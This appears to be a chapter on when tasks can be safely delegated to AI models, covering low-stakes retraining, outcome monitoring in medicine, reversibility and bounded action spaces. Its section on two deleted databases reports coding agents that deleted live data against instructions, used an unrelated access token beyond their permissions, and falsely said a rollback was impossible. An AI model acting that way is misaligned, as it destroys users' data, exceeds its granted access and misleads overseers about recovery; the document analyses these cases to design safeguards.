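Some tasks don't require a clean record. In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a setting as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. A low-stakes setting also requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or take control of resources before people respond.

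His formal version describes a model that receives inputs x[1], x[2], ..., x[T] and produces outputs y[1], y[2], ..., y[T]. It uses the following quantities:

- U[t](y) is the expected utility, meaning how well things turn out on average, if the model outputs y at step t and behaves as an aligned model would at every later step.
- ρ is a bound on how much U[t] can differ between one output and another, and so on how much harm a single decision can do.
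- k is the delay, counted in decisions. Developers can train the model on everything up to step t before it has to make the decision at step t + k.

The goal is a total utility over T decisions within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved, where O means "up to a constant factor". The permitted average shortfall per decision is therefore proportional to ρk/√T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. The product ρk is roughly the most damage the model can do before retraining corrects it. The guarantee is useful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

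In such a setting, nobody has to foresee the unusual cases. When the cases change, the model may do badly until people record the results and train it on them. Since no single decision matters much, the mistakes made in the meantime do little harm in total, and developers only need the model to do well on average. The objection that tests can't cover rare situations is therefore much weaker here.

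Standard training methods provably keep the shortfall proportional to √T when the loss function is convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest region. The loss functions of neural networks aren't convex, so the proof doesn't cover them. Christiano still expected neural networks to behave similarly, because the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with that.

Christiano's argument also assumes that people can tell good outcomes from bad ones, which he regarded as the main problem left to solve. If a bank rewards its model for repaid loans, retraining will produce a model that is good at getting loans repaid, whether or not it treats applicants fairly. He also warned that even when the stakes are low, things could get worse in thousands of small steps, none of which people understand.

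Card payments are well suited to outcome monitoring. Suppose a bank's model decides which payments to hold until the customer confirms them. It handles 1,000 payments an hour, a mistake costs at most 100 dollars, customers reply within minutes, and the bank retrains the model every hour. Then k is 1,000 and ρk is 100,000 dollars, which a bank can afford. Leaving the constant aside, the permitted shortfall ρk√T is smaller than the worst possible loss, ρT, once T exceeds k², which is a million payments, or about six weeks.

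Loans are different because the bank has to wait to see who repays. If it makes 10,000 loans a year and needs a year to judge them, k is 10,000, and T exceeds k² only after 100 million loans, or 10,000 years. That figure comes from a worst-case guarantee, and a real bank would notice serious trouble much sooner. But with loans of 10,000 dollars each, ρk is 100 million dollars, which could ruin a small bank. The bank can reduce ρk by starting with small loans, or by letting the model make only a few hundred loans until the first results are in.

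The same calculation applies to the hospital. The model reads 200 scans a day, and 1 percent of them, or two a day, show cancer. If a new flaw makes the model miss an extra tenth of these cancers, and the hospital finds out only after two years, about 146 more patients will have gone home with an undetected cancer. Re-reading scans every week costs money but can shorten the delay, so the stakes depend partly on how closely the hospital checks the model's results.

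Suppose one command from the model that runs a company's servers could permanently destroy the company's data. Then ρ is the value of the whole company, and retraining after every command (k = 1) would not help, because nothing would be left to protect. If the model has executed 100,000 commands at 1,000 a day without a disaster, the upper bound on the disaster rate is 3 in 100,000 commands, which still allows one disaster every 33 days. No realistic amount of monitoring would justify this delegation, so the company has to make the worst command less damaging or keep the model from issuing it.

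Monitoring can't justify delegating alignment research if the successor model could do irreversible harm, because a mistake in the research would show up too late, when the model was already in use.

Christiano's approach depends on constant retraining, which Dolin and colleagues advise against in medicine. They point out that a model that keeps changing is hard to audit, needs a steady supply of correct answers, and can adapt to random noise and become less accurate without anyone noticing. Each position is reasonable for different tasks. The bank with the card payments doesn't rely on any particular version's record, so it loses little when an update makes that record obsolete. A hospital that approved a model because of its record should treat each update as a new use case.

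### A system that outperformed doctors in simulation

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, shows how much an impressive test result can differ from a record of outcomes. The company published a study of it in *Science* in October 2026. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters report carried by KSL, describes a coordinating program that has AI models act as a panel of clinical experts. The panel decides what to ask the patient and which examinations and tests to order, and it interprets each result before ordering the next. Earlier medical systems usually received all the information about a patient at once, whereas doctors gather it in steps.

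EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system found the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians found it 36 percent of the time with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80 percent of the time and the physicians 47 percent.

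Chance can't explain gaps this large. With 304 cases, the margin of error on the 83 percent is about four points. The comparison somewhat favors the system, because the study didn't include the specialists or whole teams who would normally handle the hardest cases. In the emergency results, which are more relevant to an ordinary hospital, the system still leads by 33 points.

But the patients in both sets were simulated, so the study couldn't measure whether anybody got better. A hospital would have to find out several other things before delegating diagnosis to the system.

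A hospital choosing between the system and its physicians would need to know how serious the errors of each are. Among 1,000 emergency patients, the system would misdiagnose 200 and the physicians 530. Suppose that 10 percent of the system's errors were dangerous but only 3 percent of the physicians' were (both shares are invented). The system would then endanger 20 patients and the physicians about 16, even though the system made far fewer errors.

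The hospital would also need to count false alarms. Medical journals publish hard cases because the patients had something to diagnose, whereas many people in a waiting room have nothing seriously wrong. Real patients forget symptoms, describe them badly or leave before the blood test. The hospital would have to record what staff did with each diagnosis and how the patient was doing weeks later, including patients the system had sent home.

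A hospital would also have to decide which system it was monitoring. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, notes that much of the improvement came from the underlying AI models, which Microsoft's coordinating program then amplified. The best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier paper on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6 percent by itself and as much as 85.5 percent with the coordinating program. A hospital that keeps the program but replaces the underlying model should start a new record, because the model does most of the diagnosing.

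Microsoft plans to begin filling these gaps at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where real patients will interact with the system while physicians assess them independently. According to KSL, the system will first help sort emergency patients by urgency. Because physicians will assess everyone, the researchers will also see cases that the system wrongly rated as harmless, which they would miss in ordinary use.

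### How well regulators monitor medical AI

Medicine has the most experience with monitoring outcomes, but its monitoring of AI is limited. *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2024 review by Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, examined the FDA's approval documents for 692 AI devices. Only 62 (9 percent) contained a prospective study for surveillance after the device reached the market. This figure counts only published plans, and some manufacturers may monitor their devices without mentioning it in these documents.

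Nobody seems to have repeated that count on the much larger number of devices now in use, and the closest recent figures are about trials. 2 Minute Medicine's *FDA cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (2026) summarises an August 2026 analysis of 1,357 devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. The researchers could link 34 of them to registered prospective trials, and found only three that anyone had evaluated by patient outcomes, such as deaths or readmissions. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* adds that more than three quarters of the devices are for radiology, so the scan example is typical.

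Without planned studies, regulators depend on people reporting problems. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half of these more than 458 days after authorisation. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no matching report in either the FDA's adverse event database or the safety notices of 18 European countries, so an absence of reports is weak evidence that a device is safe.

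Ren and colleagues also found that 7.8 percent of the devices without a clinical performance study had been recalled, compared with 2.6 percent of those with one. Much of this difference may come from the type of device. After they adjusted for other features, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9 percent for a typical device without a study and 3.7 percent with one, and the margins of error overlapped heavily.

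The reports that do exist are often of little use. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that many entries in the FDA's database were missing, vague or misleading, and that the database has no place to record some of the main risks of AI, such as training data that don't resemble the patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse events for 5.2 percent of devices and recalls for 5.8 percent, lower rates than for comparable devices without AI. The AI devices may be safer, or staff may not recognise a model's mistake as a device failure, because a missed tumour looks like bad luck or a radiologist's error.

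### Monitoring as a statistical test

Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to replace occasional manual reviews with planned statistical tests whose error rates are known in advance. They divide the work into two stages.

In the first stage, the hospital checks whether its data have changed. It compares patients and scans from before the model's introduction with recent ones, and tests the hypothesis that both come from the same distribution. The test doesn't require any diagnoses, so the hospital can run it every week. It would detect a change caused by a new scanner before anybody knew whether the model worked on the new scans.

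In the second stage, the hospital tests whether performance has dropped by more than it is willing to accept. If M₀ is the model's accuracy before deployment, M₁ its accuracy now and τ the largest acceptable drop, the hospital starts from the hypothesis that M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ and raises an alarm if the data provide strong enough evidence against it. Without this threshold, a hospital with enough data would raise alarms over drops too small to matter. The hospital can instead test whether M₁ has fallen below a fixed minimum.

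For example, suppose the model was right on 900 of 1,000 scans before deployment, and is now right on 850 of 1,000. The hospital tolerates a drop of two points, and the observed drop is five. The standard error is about 1.5 points, so the excess of three points is about two standard errors, which is enough for an alarm at the usual 5 percent level. Now suppose the hospital has checked only 200 recent scans, of which the model got 170 right. The observed drop is the same, but the standard error is 2.7 points. There is no alarm, because the hospital hasn't checked enough scans to tell whether the drop exceeds what it tolerates.

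Average accuracy can also stay stable while accuracy for one group of patients falls. Suppose accuracy rises from 90 to 92 percent for nine-tenths of patients but falls from 90 to 70 percent for the remaining tenth, whose scans come from the new machine. Overall accuracy is then 89.8 percent, almost unchanged. Dolin and colleagues therefore also propose testing whether the errors have moved to different kinds of patient, even when the total is stable. Finding the affected group automatically is one of the problems they leave open.

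Testing more groups brings more false alarms. A hospital that monitors 100 groups at the 5 percent level can expect an average of five alarms per round even if nothing has changed. Statisticians have methods for limiting false alarms, but stricter tests need more data to detect a real drop.

The main obstacle is still the supply of correct answers. Dolin and colleagues suggest checking the scans that will be most informative, or using substitutes that arrive sooner, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. A substitute can become a less reliable guide to the outcome it stands for, so the hospital has to monitor it too. Dolin and colleagues restrict their proposal to predictive models and say it doesn't yet cover language models, whose answers can vary from one run to the next and whose users keep changing how they phrase their questions. These tests are even less suited to an AI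 agent that runs servers, because there may be no agreed list of what counts as an error.

An alarm protects patients only if somebody acts on it. Konrad and colleagues would not authorise a high-stakes use unless the organisation has set the thresholds for withdrawing the model in advance, named the person who decides and documented how quickly it acts after a breach. A hospital also needs enough radiologists to take the work back. If it let them go when it adopted the model, it would have to choose after an alarm between using a failing model and leaving scans unread.

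## Mistakes that can be undone

An alarm only comes after something has gone wrong, so whether a task is safe to delegate to a model nobody can interpret depends partly on which mistakes people can undo, and how quickly. When a model misses a tumour, the patient may die unless the hospital can still call her back, in which case she may only have some anxious weeks.

### Degree, cost and deadline

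Reversibility depends on how far people can undo an action's effects, how much money or effort that takes, and how long they have. Tomašev and colleagues define it as a matter of degree. They count making a financial trade, deleting a database and emailing an outsider as irreversible, and drafting an email or flagging a database entry as reversible. In practice, the setting matters as much as the type of action. A bank can usually sell shares that its model bought by mistake, though perhaps at a loss, and a company can restore a deleted database if it has a copy.

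A mistake can also be easy to undo for the organization that made it but not for the person it affected. If a bank wrongly refuses Dana's loan, it can approve the loan next month and lose almost nothing, but if she wanted the money for a house, somebody else may own the house by then.

The deadline is the easiest part to overlook. An undo works only if

time to notice the error + time to correct it < time until its effects become permanent

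Suppose a company makes a backup every night and keeps each one for 30 days. Its model deletes a table that the accountants use once a quarter. If an accountant notices 10 days later that the table is gone, and restoring it takes a day, the company loses very little. If she notices after 75 days, the oldest backup is from day 45 and doesn't contain the table. A missed tumour has to be found before treatment stops working. Nobody knows that date in advance, so the hospital has to allow a wide margin.

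The low-stakes setting also depends on correcting errors in time, but the concern there is that many small errors will add up. This condition applies to each action separately.

### What an undo is worth

Suppose that delegating a task saves a company 10 dollars in every case. The model fails in 5 percent of cases, and a failure costs 500 dollars if it stands or 20 if somebody undoes it. The expected value per case is then:

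- with no undo, 10 − 0.05 × 500 = −15
- with a certain undo, 10 − 0.05 × 20 = +9
- if people catch and undo 90 percent of failures, 10 − 0.05 × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 500) = +6.6

The model is equally unreliable in all three cases. The company breaks even if it undoes 62.5 percent of failures in time.

More generally, let s be the saving, p the failure rate, L the cost of a failure that stands and R the cost of one that somebody undoes. The share of failures that the company has to undo is

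(L − s/p) / (L − R)

If the model's failure rate halves to 2.5 percent, the required share drops to about 21 percent. If the failure rate stays at 5 percent but a lasting failure costs 50,000 dollars, the share rises to 99.6 percent. The company would then need more than 800 successful recovery drills in a row to show, by the 3/n rule, that it can undo failures this dependably. The ability to undo failures can therefore make up for an unreliable model when losses are moderate, but can hardly do so when they are enormous.

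Drills can also overstate how often an undo will work. An agent that deletes a database because it has an administrator's password may use the same password to delete the backups, so the undo is most likely to fail in the cases that need it.

Economists have a broader argument for keeping choices reversible. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible choice has an easily overlooked drawback if the decision-maker will know more later, because it removes the chance to act on that knowledge. Arrow and Fisher's example was a natural area that somebody could develop or preserve. If it is preserved, it can still be developed later, but development can't be undone. The chance to learn more before developing it makes waiting more valuable, even to someone who doesn't mind risk.

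For example, a company may want to hand its servers to a model and scrap the system that runs them now. In this invented case, the model has a 60 percent chance of working well, which gains the company 100, and a 40 percent chance of working badly, which loses it 120. If the company scraps the old system, its expected gain is 12 (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120). If it keeps the old system during a trial and can switch back after losing only 20, its expected gain is 52 (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20). The company should therefore be willing to pay up to 40 to maintain the old system. But if the trial is too short to reveal whether the model works, the company won't know to switch back, and the option to do so is worth nothing.

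### How engineers build an undo

The easiest method is to have the model prepare an action and let a person or another program carry it out later. For example, the model might draft an email or list the files it would delete. Some email services similarly hold each message for a few seconds after the user presses "send", but they can't get it back after that.

Staged release limits how far a mistake spreads. A company with 1,000 servers can apply the model's new setting to 10 of them, wait an hour and continue only if those 10 still work. If the setting crashes servers within 20 minutes, the company temporarily loses 10 servers instead of 1,000. A setting that fills the disks over three weeks would pass this check, because the servers would still work after an hour.

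A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. A rollback restores that state and erases every change made since. If the company takes a snapshot at midnight and the model corrupts the order records at 5 pm, a rollback loses 17 hours of orders. Many databases also log every change, so that engineers can restore the snapshot and replay the log to just before 5 pm.

If an action affects systems that the company doesn't control, the company can only offset it with a second action. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this approach for databases in *Sagas* (1987), where each step of a long job has a compensating step. For example, an agent that has booked a flight and a hotel but can't find a rental car cancels the hotel and then the flight. This only approximately restores the traveller's original position, since she may still owe a cancellation fee.

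Some effects can't be undone by any of these methods. The sender of an email can correct it or apologise, but the recipient has still read it. A company can replace a leaked password in minutes, which locks the thief out but doesn't recover what he has already copied. Nobody can replace a leaked diagnosis. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies. A court can award money to a dead person's family, but it can't restore anything to the person who died.

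### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent told him a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. Replit responded by separating the databases its agents use during development from live ones.

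The second case, in April 2026, came closer to a permanent loss. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, reported that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a credentials problem while working in a test environment. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored its backups in the same place, so a single command removed both within seconds. PocketOS's most recent copy elsewhere was about three months old. Railway later recovered the data and changed the command so that deletions take effect after a delay.

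The delay gives people longer to notice a deletion before it becomes permanent, which is the other way to satisfy the timing condition, though it doesn't make any agent more careful. Lemkin's experience also shows why nobody should rely on an agent to say whether its mistake can be undone. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up while the data was still recoverable.

### What people want before an agent acts

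In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied how people feel about handing over tasks that differ in stakes and reversibility. Twenty computer science students completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files and send messages. After each task they rated, from 1 to 5, how well it had gone, how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

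| Task | Stakes | Labelled reversible | Success | Trust | Wanted to be asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend an internship | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

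The email stands out from the other tasks. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people withdraw trust when an action is both irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone don't have this effect. The claim about stakes fits the data, since the task with the highest stakes scored much like the easy ones. But the study can't isolate the effect of reversibility, because its designers labelled both the email and the file check irreversible. A more obvious difference between these two tasks is that OpenClaw sent the email itself, but in the file check it only named the right file and left the student to submit it.

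All the students did the tasks in the same order, and they rated the email as the least successful task, so some of the lost trust may reflect worse work. Worse work less convincingly explains why they wanted to be asked first. All 20 students objected that OpenClaw had sent the email without checking with them, and one wanted a review step even though he had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written.

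Undoing a mistake at the preview stage takes no effort, but people have to notice it first. Pochampally and colleagues cite a study in which business users who weren't programmers often missed critical flaws in data analyses that an AI had produced by writing code, even after a warning that the AI makes mistakes. Pochampally and colleagues treat this as a reason to ask for confirmation before an action. It is at least as much a reason not to rely on confirmation, since someone who misses a flaw will also approve it.

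### A strike that nobody can undo

Military targeting is the extreme case, because nobody can reverse a death. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab. The school bordered a Revolutionary Guard site, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), which called for a war crimes investigation. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to two American cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a slightly lower toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children.

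The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and recommends targets. Accounts of its role at Minab differ. According to a Bloomberg investigation relayed by EconoTimes, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among its recommended targets, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted these recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm, whose numbers the Pentagon had reduced, did not assess the site.

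Other reports focus more on what people did. Middle East Eye cites a *New York Times* report that Central Command officers created the coordinates themselves, using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

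Both accounts blame outdated records, and neither describes Maven ordering the attack. They leave open whether officers would have checked the record more carefully without Maven's recommendation. The headline of International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) overstates the article's summary, which lists reliance on the AI system as one contributing factor alongside old intelligence and reduced staffing. The Pentagon's findings might settle the matter, but it had not released them by 26 November. The investigation began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were calling for the results.

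If an officer did approve the strike, somebody can at least be held to account. But the officer's review could have protected the children only if the officer had enough time and some information that didn't come from the record that called the school a military facility. One team reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, and ten teams working in parallel would have about 14 minutes. The true figure depends on how many people took part and how much they had reviewed before the war. Extra time wouldn't help an officer who spent it rereading the same record. A recent photograph of the site might have helped, or a specialist whose job was to look for schools.

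Understanding the model better probably wouldn't have prevented the strike either. If the reports are right, even a perfect explanation would have traced Maven's recommendation to the outdated record, and somebody would still have had to doubt that record.

Officers make such mistakes without AI too. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk comes from failing to check the results afterwards, not from whether a person or a machine decides. That makes sense for a campaign, which had reached 13,000 targets after a month, because what the military learns from one strike can prevent the next mistake. But the harm to the people in the school was immediately permanent, so only a check before the strike could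 have saved them. Where no such check is good enough, the remaining safeguard is to withhold the power to act from both the model and its hurried reviewers.

### Reversible steps that add up

People can also make an irreversible change through a series of reversible steps. Suppose a hospital with 20 radiologists delegates part of its scan reading to a model and doesn't replace the next radiologist who retires. If this turns out badly, it can hire another within a few months, and the same is true after the second and third retirements. But if other hospitals do the same, there are soon few radiologists left to hire, and young doctors start choosing other specialities. Training a new radiologist takes about five years, on top of medical school and the first years of practice. Each unfilled post therefore makes the delegation a little slower to reverse. If the hospital discovers after a decade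 that its model misses a certain tumour, it will need years to take the work back, although none of its decisions looked irreversible.

The staff who remain may also lose some of their skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI in some of their colonoscopies (bowel examinations). The doctors found at least one possible precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without AI afterwards. The study was observational, and the two groups of patients may have differed, but the drop is large enough to concern a hospital that relies on its doctors as a fallback.

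Software changes can also become harder to undo over time. If an agent renames a field in a company's database, an engineer could at first reverse the change in a minute. But if 40 other programs come to use the new name over the next six months, reversing it means altering all 40, and restoring a snapshot from before the change would erase six months of orders.

A hospital that judges each step separately will therefore miss their combined effect. It can instead set a minimum number of radiologists at the start and have them read some scans without seeing the model's reports. This reduces the savings from delegation, but it keeps the radiologists in practice and provides the independent readings needed to monitor outcomes. The hospital can also occasionally switch the model off for a day to check whether its staff can still do the work.

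## Limiting what the model can do

A company can also prevent a model from doing serious damage by giving it a bounded action space, which is a set of permitted actions enforced from outside the model. For example, a payment system can reject any transfer above a limit. If the company could tolerate the worst sequence of permitted actions, it doesn't need to know anything about the model.

### The worst permitted sequence

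Let a be a sequence of actions that the model could take, and H(a) the harm that this sequence would do. When a company monitors outcomes, it estimates the average harm,

Σ P(a) × H(a)

where P(a) is the probability that the model takes sequence a. When it limits the model's actions, it works out the maximum instead:

max H(a), over all permitted sequences a

P(a) depends on the model, but it doesn't appear in the maximum. The average can't exceed the maximum, so the limit holds even if the model is broken, has a hidden objective or is under an attacker's control. The limit also still holds after the model is updated, whereas a record of outcomes has to start again.

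Suppose an online shop lets an agent refund up to 50 dollars per customer, and the shop has 200 customers a day. The most the shop can lose in a day is 10,000 dollars (200 × 50), and it can work this out before the agent handles any customers. If the agent wrongly refunds the full 50 dollars to 2 percent of customers, the average loss is only 200 dollars a day, but the shop would need months of records to be confident of that figure.

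Some buyers have trouble signing up, so the shop also lets the agent create customer accounts, with no daily cap. If the payment system doesn't check that a customer has bought anything, the agent can now refund 50 dollars to each account it creates. With n new accounts, the worst daily loss is 50 × (200 + n) dollars, and n is limited only by the speed of the software. At 1,000 accounts an hour, the shop could lose 1.21 million dollars in a day.

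Each permission looks harmless by itself. The original bound relied on the shop having only 200 customers, but no system enforced that number, and the new permission let the agent change it. The shop can restore the bound by having the payment system cap total refunds at 10,000 dollars a day.

A shop that limits its AI agent to 10,000 dollars of refunds a day could still lose that much every day until somebody notices. Checking the refunds each evening would keep the total loss to 10,000 dollars, while checking once a month could let it reach 300,000. An insurer that covers 1,000 shops using the same model has to be prepared for all of them to lose 10,000 dollars on the same day. The limit also covers only the harm that somebody thought to count. An agent that refused every legitimate refund would do no harm by this measure, but the shop would soon lose its customers.

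Caps like this can help create the low-stakes setting that Christiano described, but a shop doesn't need to retrain anything if it can withstand the worst case every day until it notices the problem.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers have long had to build safe systems around parts they can't verify. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Nobody can prove that a patient in pain will press the button sensibly, so the pump has to be safe even if she doesn't.

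The computer scientist Lui Sha had set out the general idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes Sha's Simplex architecture as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. Sha illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove this for a much faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, remove or alter any, and they set a time limit. A short check then tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails or the time runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand takes the place of the fast program.

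A sorted list is easy to check, but often nobody can tell whether a single steering command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check only whether the system could still recover after carrying out the command. In a Simplex system, this takes four steps:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A decision module, which engineers have verified, predicts the state that the system would be in one step later.
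3. The module checks whether this state is recoverable, meaning that a simple backup controller could keep the system within its limits from there on.
4. If the state is recoverable, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes a system that carries out the desired command u_des if the predicted state lies in the safe set C_S, and the backup command u_b otherwise.

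A system can be within its limits and still be unable to avoid breaking them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

The decision module therefore has to act early. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop (20² / (2 × 8)). The module decides every half second, and the car covers 10 metres in that time. When the car is 40 metres from a wall, the main controller outputs a command to keep going. The module lets the command through because the car would be 30 metres away at the next decision and could still stop. At 30 metres the controller outputs the same command, but following it would leave the car 20 metres from the wall,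 which is too close to stop. The backup brakes immediately instead, and the car stops 5 metres from the wall.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the main controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a more complex main controller doesn't make the system harder to prove safe, and that engineers can replace the controller without repeating the proof. In one of their examples, the main controller was a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to crash, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

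### What the switching rule requires

The decision module needs a model of the environment, and the proof holds only if that model is accurate. On ice, the same car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared and need 100 metres to stop. A module that assumed a dry road would still start braking 30 metres from the wall, and the car would hit it at almost 17 metres per second.

Engineers could assume ice all year, but the backup would then keep taking over when there was no danger. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this trade-off in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They work out safe regions for different conditions in advance, and the system assembles the appropriate one while a robot is driving. They tested the method on a real robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. The decision module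 took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, which was fast enough to check every command.

Someone also has to define "safe" precisely enough for a program to test it. This is easy when safety means keeping a certain distance from a wall, but much harder when it means protecting a patient's health or a company's reputation.

Finally, the backup has to work. Sha requires proof that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple one, that the simple part runs on time, and that it still works when the expected kinds of fault occur. He cites the Boeing 777, whose backup controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The newer and more complicated controller is supposed to keep the aircraft in conditions the older one could handle.

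Like the refund agent, a system with several controllers can be unsafe even when each controller has its own safeguard. Phan, Yang and colleagues, in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied a small rover that must never run out of power. When its battery runs low, the planning software sends it back to the last charging station it visited. This works only if the trip back takes no more energy than the trip out. The navigation software could avoid every obstacle, as its own safeguard requires, and still take a detour that left the rover stranded. So when the planning software switches to its backup, the navigation software has to switch too.

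### Shielding a system that learns

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar idea to software that learns by trial and error. Such software has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad, which is unacceptable if one of them could flood a building. A shield is a program, computed in advance, that prevents unsafe actions both during training and afterwards. It can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or let the learner choose freely and replace any unsafe choice.

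Their example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The learner opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. The water level must stay below 100 litres, and once the learner opens the valve, it has to leave it open for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres flow in per second, and there may be no outflow. Opening the valve at 93 litres could therefore raise the level to 99, which is allowed, but opening it at 94 could raise the level to 100. The shield prevents the learner from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, and interferes no more than necessary.

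To compute the shield, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the task as a game against the environment. The shield permits an action only if the tank can still be kept from overflowing or running dry afterwards, whatever the environment does within the limits of the model. If the inflow were really 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could raise the level to 102 and overflow the tank, even though the shield had worked as designed.

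The number of situations a shield has to cover grows quickly, and the game for this one tank already has 602 states. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes shields much simpler to produce, but demonstrates them in grid worlds where an agent has to avoid lava or a pursuer.

### Permissions on a company's servers

No one can build a complete shield for an agent that runs a company's servers. Nobody has a model that predicts what every command will do across thousands of interacting programs, and "the servers are working properly" is too vague for a program to test. Even stopping the agent, the obvious backup, can do harm if it is halfway through moving a database. Companies therefore mostly restrict which actions the agent can take, without trying to predict the results of each one.

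The basic rule is least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its task requires. An agent that investigates slow web pages needs to read performance data but doesn't need to delete anything. Listing what the agent may do is also safer than listing what it may not. There are many ways to destroy a database, and whoever writes a list of forbidden commands will probably miss one. If a list of allowed commands leaves out one the agent needs, the agent only has to ask for permission.

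A company with 40 web servers might start with these permissions:

| The agent may | Limit enforced outside the agent | Worst result in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Read performance data | No access to customer records | None, if the agent can't send the data anywhere |
| Restart web servers | Two at a time | 5 percent less capacity all day |
| Rent extra servers | 500 dollars a day | 500 dollars wasted |
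| Do anything else | A person approves it first | Depends on that person |

The company can accept the worst day in every row but the last without knowing anything about the model. But the agent in the running example is also allowed to install software, change settings and delete data. If it can install any software, it can do whatever that software can do, which makes the other limits meaningless. The company could instead let the agent choose from a list of programs that its engineers have examined. It could also delay every deletion, as Railway now does. Settings are the hardest to limit, because one wrong value can disable a server, but the company can at least enforce a staged release.

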